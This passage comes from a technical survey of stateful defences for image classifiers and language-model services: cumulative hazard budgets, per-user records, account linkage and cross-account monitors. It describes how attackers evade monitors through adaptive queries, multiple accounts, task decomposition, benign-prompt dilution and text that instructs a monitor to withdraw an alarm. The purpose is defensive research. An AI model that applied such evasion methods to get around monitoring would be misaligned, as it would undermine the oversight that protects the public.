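The 2019 defence was defeated for a different reason. Feng and colleagues didn't need to hide their attacks from it, because ordinary attacks had become efficient enough that replacing banned accounts was practical. The six attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time and needed between 2 and 21 accounts. The two that needed only two or three had an easier task than in the 2019 tests, since any wrong label counted as a success. But even an attack that saw only labels and had to produce a particular wrong one needed just 1,063 queries and 21 accounts. That is almost exactly the number of accounts predicted by the rule of one detection per 51 queries.

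None of the repairs that Feng and colleagues tested on Blacklight helped much. Loosening the similarity threshold to catch less similar pictures raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Changing the size of the windows and the rounding steps left attack success rates at 80% or higher. They also replaced the fingerprint with each of two well-known image hashes and tried one adapted attack on each, which succeeded 99% and 96% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left attack success rates between 63% and 95%.

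They also discussed hiding the rejection by returning a random label. They expected that an attacker could still recognise random labels from their distribution. Returning random labels would also be a strange way to protect a classifier, since an honest user who sent the same photo twice might get a wrong label the second time.

A small test suggests that stateful defences for text classifiers can be defeated too. On 100 film reviews, Blacklight cut the success rate of a standard attack, which swaps words for synonyms to fool a classifier that judges the reviews, from 100% to 0%. The adapted version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time, though it changed a fifth of the words on average, which a human reader might well notice.

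### Detection and false alarms

Loosening the threshold catches more attackers and more honest users, and Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how well any threshold can do. They assume that the feature extractor stretches the distance between two pictures by a factor of at least K_L and at most K_U. Let M be the average distance between two natural pictures, α the false-alarm rate, and δ the random change that the attacker makes to a picture. Then:

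detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)

The limit R comes from how high a service can set the threshold, τ. The defence misses any change larger than τ/K_L, because stretching puts it outside the threshold. Raising τ would catch larger changes, but any two natural pictures closer together than τ/K_U always set off a false alarm. Natural pictures are M apart on average, so a service that tolerates a false-alarm rate of at most α can't raise τ above K_U × M / (1 − α). Dividing this maximum by K_L gives R.

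In this formula, R and the highest possible detection rate both increase if the service accepts more false alarms. If the attacker makes larger random changes, fewer of them fall within R, so that maximum rate falls.

But the limit is very loose. K_U can't be smaller than K_L, so R is always at least M, the average distance between two unrelated pictures. In the attacks that Li, Shan and colleagues measured, consecutive pictures were at least 20 times closer than that, so the limit is practically 100%. Raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% makes R less than 1% larger. The theorem is therefore compatible with a nearly perfect defence and can't explain why Blacklight failed.

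Hooda and colleagues ran Blacklight and PIHA on large samples of pictures with many different thresholds. Higher detection always came with more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's pictures moved further apart. But widely spaced pictures also give the attacker a poorer idea of which direction to move in. This fits Feng and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, where the adapted attack needed about 1.7 times as many queries but still succeeded.

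Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against attackers who could make changes four times as large as usual, and its detection rate for two of the five attacks fell to 40%. Lowering the required number of matching hashes from 25 to 15 brought the rate for one of them back up to 95% but left the other at 40%. It also raised the false alarm rate from almost zero to 0.74%.

The risk of false alarms also grows with the size of the store. Hooda and colleagues' theorem defines a false alarm as a match between two natural pictures, but a defence with a shared store compares each new picture with all the earlier ones. If two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a new picture has about a 0.1% chance of matching something in a store of a million pictures, and nearly a 10% chance in a store of 100 million. Clearing the store regularly therefore reduces false alarms for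 honest users as well as saving space.

### Judging groups instead of pairs

Blacklight and PIHA reject a query only if it is too close to a single earlier picture, so an attacker who knows roughly where the threshold lies can stay just outside it every time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent this by judging whole groups of related pictures.

Their defence links each new picture to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are too different, and scores the link by the share of hashes they have in common. Linked pictures form a group, and the group's score is the sum of its links' scores. If a pairwise defence rejects pictures that share half their hashes with an earlier one, an attacker can get every picture through by keeping the overlap at 40%. But after 100 pictures, the attacker's group has 99 links and a score of 39.6, whereas two holiday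 photos that happen to share 40% of their hashes score 0.4.

A statistical outlier test picks out groups with unusually high scores. A neural network then analyses how the links are arranged, because attack pictures tend to cluster around a series of points while ordinary ones link up haphazardly. The network is used only on groups of more than 15 pictures, since smaller ones have too little structure to judge. The service keeps the 20 most suspicious groups in memory, moves the rest to disk and clears everything every 24 hours.

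The new defence reduced the average success rate of the adapted attacks to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. It flagged an attack after about 20 queries on average, later than the roughly five needed by the older two, but still early in a search that usually takes hundreds or thousands. The highest success rates against it were 20% and 18%, for two attacks on CIFAR-10 that can sometimes find a mistake within ten queries, before the group of queries is large enough to examine.

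Judging groups also helped honest users. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the defences on individual frames from videos of people's faces, which are nearly identical but harmless. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of them and PIHA 23.66%, while the new defence flagged only 0.23%. The older defences had reported low false-alarm rates on photo collections because ordinary pictures differ greatly from one another.

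The 4.08% is encouraging but calls for some caution. Feng and colleagues designed their adaptation to evade a threshold on pairs, and an attacker who tried to keep the groups small or scattered might do better. The neural network had also been trained on examples of the same six basic attacks. Blacklight also reported 0% attack success, including for adaptive attacks its designers had thought of, before Feng and colleagues found one that worked.

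### What carries over to a hazard budget

The 2019 defence has the same weakness as a hazard budget tracked separately for each account, because every new account brings a fresh allowance. The number of accounts an image attacker needed fell from hundreds to a handful as attackers learned to succeed with fewer queries. In the same way, a user who finds a shorter route to the harmful result, or gets more from each answer, needs fewer accounts.

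Blacklight avoided the problem by pooling all users' queries, but a chat service can't do the same. Two strangers almost never send near-identical photographs, so a match is good evidence that the same person sent both. A match between two questions to a chat service is much weaker evidence, because students and attackers can ask for the same thing in the same words. A shared store can also reject honest queries that resemble each other, as Blacklight did with nearly a third of the video frames.

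Rejection feedback poses much the same problem for cumulative limits on AI answers. A user who sees which requests the service refuses can learn how it counts requests against their budget, and may find wordings that it undercounts. The service could limit probing by counting refused requests too, but someone who innocently rewords a refused question would lose part of their budget each time. Delaying refusals, as Chen and colleagues proposed for bans, is much riskier here, because one extra answer might give a user the last piece they need, while a few extra labels hardly help an image attacker who needs a thousand.

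Deleting stored queries weakens a cumulative limit far more than it weakens Blacklight. An image attacker who waits for the daily reset gains only about one query, whereas a chat user gets the whole allowance back. A ledger that stores only a user's last 1,000 requests has the weakness that Chen and colleagues priced at $1,500, because the user can push out older requests by sending harmless ones. A running total that the service never clears avoids both problems.

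A decomposed task also has to be detected earlier than an image attack. Catching an image attacker at the 20th query is early enough, because the first 19 labels are of little use without the rest of the search. In a decomposed task, each answer remains useful even after the user is banned. If the task is split into ten pieces, a defence that needs 20 queries to recognise a pattern would react after the user had all of them.

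All of these defences rely on the attacker's queries resembling each other, because the search can't work otherwise. The biggest difference is that the pieces of a decomposed task don't have to resemble each other at all. Someone baking a cake might ask about oven temperatures and then about whipping egg whites, and the two questions would have hardly a word in common. A similarity check would miss someone who asks ten unrelated questions and combines the answers, and it would flag a confused student who rewords the same question five times.

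Adding up many weak signals, as Li, Zhang and colleagues do, could still be useful for a hazard budget. But the service would have to link requests by the tasks their answers help with, which requires a list of hazardous tasks and their parts. Isak and Dressman's record of "k of n components" works this way. It can connect a request about the oven to one about egg whites only if baking a cake is already on the list.

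## What a ledger for a language model stores

A service that can link all of a user's requests across conversations still has to decide what to keep. Researchers have tried five kinds of record: the user's latest messages, the most suspicious messages, a running summary, a single score, and a list of the capabilities the user has obtained. A capability here is a part of a harmful task that an answer has supplied.

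Most of these records serve detectors, which try to flag harmful users or conversations. A cumulative limit needs a more exact record, because the service has to know how much help each user has already had, including users who don't look suspicious.

### One user, five records

Take baking a cake as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and divide it into five parts. A user gets four of the parts in four sessions, where a session is one conversation. A 1 means that an answer in that session supplied the part:

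| Session | Quantities | Mixing | Tin | Oven | Icing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The user received six useful answers, in the order quantities, mixing, icing, quantities again, mixing again and oven temperature. Suppose that each message store has room for three messages. Suppose also that a classifier rates the suspiciousness of the icing question at 0.4, quantities at 0.3, mixing at 0.2 and the oven at 0.1. The five records then look like this:

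| Record | What enters | How it changes | Size | After session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest k messages | every message | the newest pushes out the oldest | k messages | quantities, mixing, oven |
| m most suspicious messages | a message that outscores a stored one | it replaces the lowest-scoring one | m messages | icing, quantities, quantities |
| Running summary | every message, in condensed form | a model updates the summary | fixed | "asks a lot about baking" |
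| Single score | a risk estimate or charge for each message | a formula combines it with the old score | one number | 6, if each answer adds 1 |
| Capability list | each part that an answer supplied | the part's entry goes from 0 to 1 and stays there | one bit per capability | 1 1 0 1 1 |

Only the capability list shows that the user has four of the five parts. The latest messages no longer include the icing, and three questions about train times would push out the rest. The list of suspicious messages covers quantities twice but omits the oven question, which looked too innocent to store. The score counts repeats, so it is higher than the number of parts.

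### Latest messages and most suspicious messages

Brown and colleagues compared the two kinds of message store. They first needed harmful tasks to test them on, and the existing ones were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a well-known multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, without refusing. An attacker has no reason to split up a question that the model will answer anyway. Their pipeline therefore makes new questions in four steps:

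1. GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions to make them more dangerous while keeping the topic.
2. Three strong models that are willing to answer try each question. The pipeline keeps the questions on which all three agree, since agreement suggests that the answer is right.
3. It keeps only those that a safety-trained Claude model refuses.
4. It drops those that weak models can answer, keeping a question only if they get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

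About 1% of the candidates survived, which left 50 biology questions. Another 15 cover computer security.

GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Decomposition, in which a weak model split the questions up, put the pieces to GPT-5 and combined the answers, raised it to 50.6%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, decomposition reached 65.6%, slightly less than the 67.3% of a simple jailbreak.

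The detection tests used pieces of these refused questions as harmful prompts and pieces of ordinary WMDP questions as harmless ones. The main measure is AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of harmful cases a detector catches against the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags at each alarm threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one.

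For example, suppose a detector gives two harmful users scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless users scores of 0.5 and 0.2. It correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless user, missing only 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that assessed each prompt separately. It reached an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on decomposed questions. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, but a real service wouldn't have the attacker's own prompts to train on, so this test favoured the defender.

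Storing a user's latest messages lets the classifier judge the user instead of a single prompt. The number stored depends on how much text the classifier can read, which Brown and colleagues put at about 30 prompts. This worked well when every second prompt was harmful. But it depends on harmful requests coming close together, and precision fell as more harmless prompts separated them.

Their own defence keeps the prompts that the trained Llama Guard rated most harmful, up to 30 per user. A classifier reads these prompts, starting with the worst, and labels the user harmful or benign. The service refuses all further requests from a user labelled harmful. Harmless prompts can't push anything out of this buffer, because they get low ratings and never enter it.

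In the tests, each user had a history of 10 to 400 prompts. Judging the buffer instead of single prompts raised the trained Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Spotting a pattern across 30 prompts therefore seems to need a more capable model. Given pairs of one harmful and one harmless user, Llama 3 70B would still rate the harmless user as more suspicious in 14 of every 100.

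An AUC of 0.86 may not be enough for a usable detector, because AUC doesn't reflect how rare harmful users are. Suppose one user in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them (its recall) while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be less than 1%.

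Brown and colleagues measured what happens to precision when an attacker dilutes harmful prompts with benign ones. With the threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases, they found:

| Share of harmful prompts | Precision when judging single prompts | Precision with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

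The buffer performs far better, but more than four in five of its flags are still wrong. If a service blocked users based on these flags, most of the people it blocked would be innocent. The test is harder than real life in one respect, because even the harmless users ask only about hazardous subjects.

The buffer column is also hard to interpret. It counts users, while the other column appears to count prompts, so the two have different base rates. If these histories also had at most 400 prompts, then at a rate of one harmful prompt in 4,000, at least nine in ten of the "harmful" users would have sent no harmful prompts, and we couldn't learn much about detection from a precision of 17.4%.

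The buffer has a more basic weakness for enforcing a cumulative limit. Brown and colleagues assume that harmful prompts look at least slightly more harmful on average than benign ones, but this assumption holds less well the better an attacker splits up the task. In the cake example, the innocent-looking oven question never enters the buffer, so it can't count towards the limit.

### Keeping everything

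If dropping messages causes the trouble, a service could keep the entire history and have a model read it. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. The benchmark covers AI agents that do a job for a company, such as customer support, under a written policy. An attack gets the agent to break the policy over several sessions, for example by leaking data. This harm differs from a user collecting dangerous knowledge, but the monitor still has to connect sessions that look harmless separately.

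The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request, resemble an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the monitor in three set-ups. It judged each session separately, read the full log of all sessions at once, or read a buffer of up to 50 entries ranked by how much they stood out.

Azarafrooz then had another model reword the sessions the first set-up had flagged, so that they sounded like authorised work. The rewording kept file names, web addresses and other details that could help a monitor connect the sessions.

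| What the monitor reads | Attacks flagged, original wording | Attacks flagged, reworded | False alarms in the 14 harder harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| Buffer of 50 | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The full log did no better than single sessions on the reworded attacks, even though it contained every message. The longest log took up less than 15% of the text the model can read at once, so length wasn't the obstacle. In six reworded scenarios, the model flagged a session when it read that session alone, but let the whole scenario pass when the same session was surrounded by ordinary work.

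It's less clear why the buffer did better. The attack scenarios contain 22 to 40 messages, so the buffer had room for all of them unless it splits messages into smaller entries. The gain may then come from merging similar messages, from presenting the most striking ones first, or from the different instructions the model received with the buffer. Azarafrooz warns that the samples are too small to rank the set-ups with confidence, and all the models came from one company.

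A buffer also requires repeated computation. A model can reuse its earlier work on a text only up to the first change, so every time the ranking changes, it has to process the text again from there. Brown and colleagues expected their buffer to change rarely, but in Azarafrooz's tests, an average of only 44% of the buffer stayed in place from one check to the next.

Stored text can also influence the model that reads it. If a monitor reads raw messages, a user can write one that it takes as an instruction rather than as evidence, for instance to withdraw an alarm. CSTM-Bench counts the attack as missed if the monitor complies. A numerical record avoids this problem, although the model that produces the numbers still has to read the messages.

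### Running summaries

A summary has a fixed size however long the history gets. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built one for monitoring a single conversation. It isn't written in words. A small neural network turns each user message into a list of numbers, and a second network combines them with a stored list that stands for the conversation so far. The update is:

h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_(t−1) + z_t × n_t

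Here h is the stored summary, n_t is the new content from message t, and z_t sets how much of the old summary the new content replaces. The network calculates z_t separately for each number in the summary, using weights learned in training. The summary has three layers of 2,048 numbers each, which would take up about 12 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A classifier then uses the summary and the latest message to estimate whether the conversation is harmful.

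This monitor reached an F1 of 0.84 on 210 multi-message jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations, while the best open alternatives scored 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it's high only when both are high. Albrethsen and colleagues, who work at a security company, ran the comparison themselves.

The formula also shows how a summary can lose information. If z_t is 0.1 for 20 harmless messages in a row, only 12% of the earlier summary is left. The network can learn to keep z_t near zero when a message is irrelevant, but the longest conversation in the test had 49 turns, and a user's account may have thousands. Nobody can tell which answers the numbers in the summary reflect, so the service couldn't explain a refusal or correct a mistake.

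A summary in words, like OpenAI's safety summaries, is readable, but the model that writes it must leave details out before anyone knows which ones will matter. Isak and Dressman make this objection to compressed records in general. For example, code for sending emails looks ordinary until the same user obtains a fake login page three weeks later, and by then the summary may no longer mention the code.

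### Single scores

The smallest possible record is one number, and whether it can enforce a limit depends on the formula that updates it. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that an average can't enforce a cumulative limit. If every message in a conversation has a risk of 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one message and after 20, so an alarm set at 0.7 never goes off. Giving later messages more weight makes no difference, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that same number.

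Corll's replacement starts from the riskiest message so far, and adds a bonus for persistence and another for variety:

score = highest risk + 0.45 × share of messages with any risk + 0.15 × (number of kinds of risk − 1)

The score also includes bonuses for steadily rising risk and repeated requests. Four messages of the same kind, each with a risk of 0.5, now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the service blocks the conversation.

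The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations, most of them assembled from published attack phrases, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign ones. But it scores each message's risk by searching for known suspicious phrases, and it caught none of the attacks in two sets that used innocuous wording. Corll believes phrase matching can't detect such attacks, but a cumulative limit has to deal with them.

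Despite the paper's title, the formula doesn't really accumulate. The middle term depends on the share of messages that are risky, so harmless messages lower it. If the same four risky messages appear in a conversation of 40, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.545, and the service allows it.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a running sum that goes back to a 1954 method for spotting changes in a stream of measurements. After each message, the monitor estimates the risk r_t that the model will give in to a jailbreak, and converts it to log-odds, Λ_t = log(r_t / (1 − r_t)). It then subtracts κ, the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to the sum:

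G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ)

An alarm goes off when G reaches a set level. Suppose the level is 4, each suspicious message adds 1 to G, and each message that looks safer than average subtracts 0.5. Four suspicious messages in a row trigger the alarm. But if two safe-looking messages follow each suspicious one, G returns to zero before the next suspicious message arrives, and the alarm never goes off. Like a store of the latest messages, this rule can miss suspicious messages that are spread out.

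Subtracting κ keeps the sum near zero in a typical harmless conversation, because the log-odds there stay close to κ. When the sum is high but still below the alarm level, the monitor simulates how the conversation might continue with a hostile user and with a harmless one. If the two outcomes differ greatly, it raises the alarm early.

On three sets of test conversations, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, compared with at most 0.55 turns for the eight other methods. It went off in 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. An early warning is useful if the attack leads up to one harmful answer. In a decomposed task there may be no such answer, in which case Yan and colleagues' measure of success doesn't apply.

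*THRD* (2026) describes another monitor for single conversations, which also scores the risk as the conversation goes on. Once it refuses a message, it refuses every later one without checking it, so the user can't bring the risk score back down with harmless messages. A false alarm does limited damage because the user can start a new conversation. If the same rule applied to a whole account, a single false alarm would lock out an innocent person.

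### A list of what the user has obtained

Starting a new conversation clears all of these scores, and Isak and Dressman measured how much that helps an attacker. They used two harmful tasks, one about phishing and one about an incendiary weapon, which an expert had split into parts. They gave the parts to nine models in a single message, over several messages in one conversation, or in separate sessions. They counted an attempt as a success if the combined results earned at least half the points on a checklist for the task.

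In 1,080 attempts, the success rate was 18.7% when the task was sent in a single message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation and 37.4% when it was spread across sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the task was spread out, which is consistent with the models refusing because they detect the overall aim.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were not noticeably more vulnerable when the parts came in separate sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned no points on the weapon task however the parts arrived. But an attacker who can choose the model needs only one that is vulnerable. Two tasks with 20 attempts per combination are too few to rank the models.

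Their detector, Magnet, stores a capability list. Experts first divide each attack of concern into parts, as with the cake. After a session, a language model reads the assistant's answers, without the user's messages, and marks which of the listed capabilities they supplied. The result is a row of ones and zeros, v_j for session j. Magnet combines the rows with a bitwise OR, which gives 1 in each position where at least one row has a 1:

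V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

In the cake example, V develops like this:

- after session 1: 1 0 0 0 0 (one of five parts)
- after session 2: 1 1 0 0 1 (three of five)
- after session 3: 1 1 0 0 1 (still three, because both answers were repeats)
- after session 4: 1 1 0 1 1 (four of five)

Magnet flags the user when V covers a chosen fraction of the parts of any one attack. It flags this user after session 4 if the fraction is 80%, or after session 2 if it is 60%. A thousand sessions about train times would not change V, since they add only zeros. For 1,000 capabilities, the list takes 125 bytes per user.

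Reading only the answers has an advantage over judging the user's intent. A false claim to be a student or a film-maker may mislead a monitor that reads the request, but it doesn't change what the answer contains. The model that reads the answers can still miss a capability or mark one that isn't there.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judges each session separately and stores nothing. The other is their own version of a suspicious-message buffer, with 20 places. It ranks messages by how closely they resemble descriptions of known attacks. All three used the same language model:

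| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1. Keeping any memory at all raises recall by more than 27 points. The choice between a buffer and a capability list matters much less here, with a gap of three points in recall, or about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks.

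The harmless scenarios used to measure the high precision came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. A chemistry teacher or security tester who legitimately collects many of the listed parts would be a harder test.

Adding more benign sessions barely changed the accuracy of all three detectors in this study, whereas Brown and colleagues found that such dilution hurt detection badly. One likely reason is that the buffer here ranks messages by their resemblance to the same attacks used in the test, so benign messages rarely displace the relevant ones.

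Duplication did hurt the buffer. It relies on its 20 highest-ranked messages covering different parts of the attack, and copies of one part can fill all 20 places. In a sample of 100 attacks, the buffer's recall rose from 59% without extra copies to 71% with 15 copies of one session's messages, then fell to 44% with 20 copies and 43% with 25. Magnet's recall fell from 73% without copies to 66% with 25.

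Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%, although it shouldn't have fallen, because OR ignores repeats. The variation must come from the step that extracts the capabilities, which may give different results from run to run or work less well on longer text. The buffer's drop at 20 copies is larger than this variation, but smaller differences between the two detectors may be noise.

Isak and Dressman acknowledge other limits. The list covers only attacks that experts have already thought of and divided into parts. Every part counts equally, though some are surely harder to get than others, and the 50% threshold for a successful attack is a convention. They also assume that the attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt to the detector.

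### Which records can carry a budget

For a numerical budget, the total must rise whenever an answer gives the user something new, and harmless requests must not bring it down. The service also has to know before it sends an answer what the new total would be. Most of the records fail at least one of these tests:

- The latest messages and the most suspicious messages can only support a detector. Both stores drop messages that the user has already benefited from.
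- A running summary is also only good for detection, since it has no unit in which to express a limit.
- A single score can carry a budget if it's a plain sum of charges. Yan and colleagues' score goes back down, and Corll's is partly an average, so both are detectors.
- A capability list can carry a budget, because the number of ones never falls.

Magnet itself is a detector. It reads a session's answers after the model has given them, so in the cake example the user already has the oven temperature when the flag goes up. To turn the list into a budget, the service would hold back each draft answer, extract its capabilities v, and compare them with the stored list V:

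charge = ones in (V OR v) − ones in V

With a budget of three parts, the user in the example reaches the limit in session 2. Both answers in session 3 add nothing to the total, so the service can send them. The answer about the oven would bring the total to four, so the service refuses it. If the service used a plain sum with the same budget, it would have refused the repeats in session 3. If some parts are more dangerous than others, the service can give each part its own weight and add up the weights instead of counting parts.

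The same part may belong to several attacks or have harmless uses. Code for sending emails, for example, is useful for both phishing and a club newsletter. The service therefore needs a separate total for each listed attack, or the parts of unrelated tasks would add up to a refusal. It could compute these totals from the one stored list of parts.

Not counting repeats toward the limit also creates a loophole. A vague answer and a detailed one can set the same bit, so a user who first asks in general terms could get the details later without using any more of the limit. The service could store a level from 0 to 3 for each part and keep the highest level reached, so that added detail counts toward the limit. But the extraction step would then have to grade how useful each answer is, which is harder than noting whether a part is present. Any part marked by mistake stays on the list for as long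 as the service keeps the list.

A service could also combine records, using the capability list for counting and keeping a small buffer with the text of the answers that set each bit. A person could then check a disputed refusal against the text. The service could also use the text to update old entries when experts add a new attack to the list, since the bits record only the capabilities that were being tracked at the time.

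## Which requests can be counted together

A service can use a capability list to enforce a limit only if it adds each answer to the right person's list. A chat service can't directly tell who sent a request, so it has to work out which requests belong in one record from the account name, network address and perhaps payment card that come with them. The identifier it files them under is the linkage key.

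### The choice of key

Every key separates some requests that belong together or combines some that don't:

| Linkage key | What it wrongly separates | What it wrongly combines |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | one person's different chats | almost nothing |
| Account | one person's several accounts | people who share a login |
| Organisation | one person's work and private use | colleagues with unrelated jobs |
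| End-user identifier sent by an app | one person's use of several apps | users for whom the app sends no identifier |
| Payment card or device | one person's several cards or devices | families, or staff with a company card |
| No key, one record for all | nothing | everybody |

Many people use a language model through another company's app, so the model's provider sees only the app's account. To distinguish between users, the app can attach an end-user identifier to each request, which is a string that stands for the person who sent it. Some providers now require this. OpenAI advises developers to hash the username or email address so that it can link a user's requests without learning who the user is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the app can send a session ID instead, but their query history and cumulative limit would then start over with every session.

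The provider depends on the app to give each person one lasting identifier. OpenAI's *Safety checks* asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening a new account. A developer who doesn't do this can weaken the limit without the provider noticing.

If an app sends no user identifiers, all its users share one record. OpenAI warns that it may then temporarily suspend the whole organisation's access over suspicious cybersecurity activity, whereas with identifiers it may suspend only the user concerned. The same problem affects intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter sends requests without an identifier under a single identity for the whole customer account, so a block triggered by one end user can affect everyone else on that account.

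A cumulative limit would cause trouble much sooner than a block would. If a reseller's 1,000 customers share one key and a cap of three pieces, three harmless questions use up the allowance for all of them.

### Splitting and merging

Sun, Zhao and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through accounts and other data. An access coalition is one or more people who can combine all the answers they receive, such as one person with four accounts or four friends with one account each. A cumulative limit should apply to the coalition, but the service can only count requests by linkable group.

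If the service splits a coalition across several groups, the limit fails and the ledger doesn't show it. In the ten-piece task, four accounts would have totals of 3, 3, 3 and 1, all within the cap. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor deliberately poses as many, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits to a 2002 paper by Douceur. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that outsiders used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers and train their own models.

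If the service merges several coalitions into one group, the limit still holds, because nobody in the group can get more than the group's cap. But honest members will be refused some answers because of other members' requests. A provider will therefore prefer larger groups if it mainly fears a catastrophe, and smaller ones if it mainly fears losing customers.

A network address identifies users only coarsely, since everyone in a household or university may share one. Khilar used hashed addresses instead of accounts to study chat logs, and notes that they group together users who share one. Isak and Dressman left such identifiers to future work, so Magnet's 75% recall applies to the favourable case where an attacker uses only one account.

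### Linking accounts by what they ask

When identifiers fail to link accounts, a service can look for accounts whose requests seem to serve the same purpose. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this for AI agents working on computer security tasks.

Researchers tested how well a standard monitor detects attacks spread over several accounts. On ten hard security exercises, a weaker model solved none alone but 37% when it could delegate disguised parts of the work to separate instances of GPT-5.2, which were never shown the overall aim. The monitor, which judges one agent's context at a time, caught about 20% of these attacks. At similar false-alarm rates, it caught practically all attacks that were split in the same way within a single conversation. The monitor relies on the evidence being in one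 place, and an attack distributed across accounts leaves it in several.

Their own monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request, together with its context, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster, which is a group of similar requests from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
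4. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, the monitor escalates the case.
5. A language model then reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and decides whether to allow it.

In the fourth step, the monitor adds up the highest scores in the cluster. Suppose it refuses a single request only if it scores at least 0.8, but escalates a cluster when the top three scores add up to at least 1.5. Requests from three accounts that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 would each pass a standard monitor, but their total of 1.6 triggers a review.

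Clusters also make the monitor fast enough for live use. Checking a new request against a million earlier ones takes a million comparisons, but only 2,000 if the earlier requests are grouped into 2,000 clusters. The language model in the last step is slow, but only a small share of requests reach it. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues mixed attacks on 50 tasks into harmless traffic from coding and web agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests:

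| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

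The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the number of harmful steps before a refusal fell from 37.2 to 25.4 on a measure that reflects the slowest detections. Part of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks, since the measure counts every step of a missed attack.

According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't clearly show the narrowing, because the gap in attacks caught is about 11 points at the larger scale and 6 to 12 at the smaller one. It does show that more harmless traffic makes detection harder for both monitors. A public chat service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

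False alarms would already be a serious problem at that scale. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of 4.30% means the monitor would interrupt about 1,170 harmless ones with a refusal. Even if it caught all 272 harmful ones, four in five of the conversations it interrupted would be harmless. The harmless traffic was also mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so the test provides little evidence about how the monitor would treat security students and professionals, who ask for the same things as the attackers.

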